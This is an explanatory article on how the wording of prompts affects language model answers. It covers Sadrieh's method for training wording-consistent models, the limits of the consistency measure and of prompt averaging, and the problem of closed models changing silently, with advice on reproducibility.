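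In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh tried to train models to answer consistently however a question was worded. He trained four models on 48 datasets, with several wordings of each question, and then gave them 11 unfamiliar tests. On average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst wordings depended on the particular question, so picking the best wording overall would not remove that part.

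Simply mixing the wordings during training raised accuracy but didn't reliably make answers more consistent. Sadrieh found a possible reason, which is that different wordings of the same question can push a weight in opposite directions during training. In a small Llama model, at least two wordings conflicted in this way for 57% of the weights, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh's method discards the smallest pushes, finds the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the pushes that agree with it.

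The method roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two smallest models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, but the 1-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy. The method had no advantage over the alternatives in the two models with 8 billion parameters, where training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

These methods suit a researcher who uses a model as a tool, for instance to label texts. They are less suitable for studying the model itself, because users talk to the original model, not a calibrated or retrained one.

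### Steady errors and changing models

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Sadrieh looked at the six questions on which an ordinarily trained model changed its answer most often. After the new training, the model gave the same answer under every wording on four of them, and on one it was always wrong. Sadrieh's measure of consistency excludes questions that a model never gets right, so that constant failure doesn't count as success. But it also excludes any question that the model sometimes got right before the training and always gets wrong afterward, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

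Averaging over prompts has the same limit. If all 20 prompts in the misconduct study exaggerate the model's readiness to report by 8 points, the average will also be 8 points too high, and its standard error of 1.4 will not reflect that bias. Detecting the bias requires outside evidence, such as human labels for some of the texts or a record of what the model does in a real task.

Vaccaro warns that a company may change how a closed model behaves while the model's name and version stay the same. If a researcher runs one prompt in March and another in April, such a change could look like an effect of wording. No design fully solves this problem, but running the prompts in mixed order spreads any change across all of them, and repeating a few fixed prompts at the start and end can reveal a large one. Because models can change in this way, *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025) considers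 it vital to report the date of access.

Researchers using an open model can keep the exact file and repeat most runs word for word if they use fixed-order or 32-bit computation. If the model is closed, they should save every prompt and reply, because the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone tries to repeat the study.
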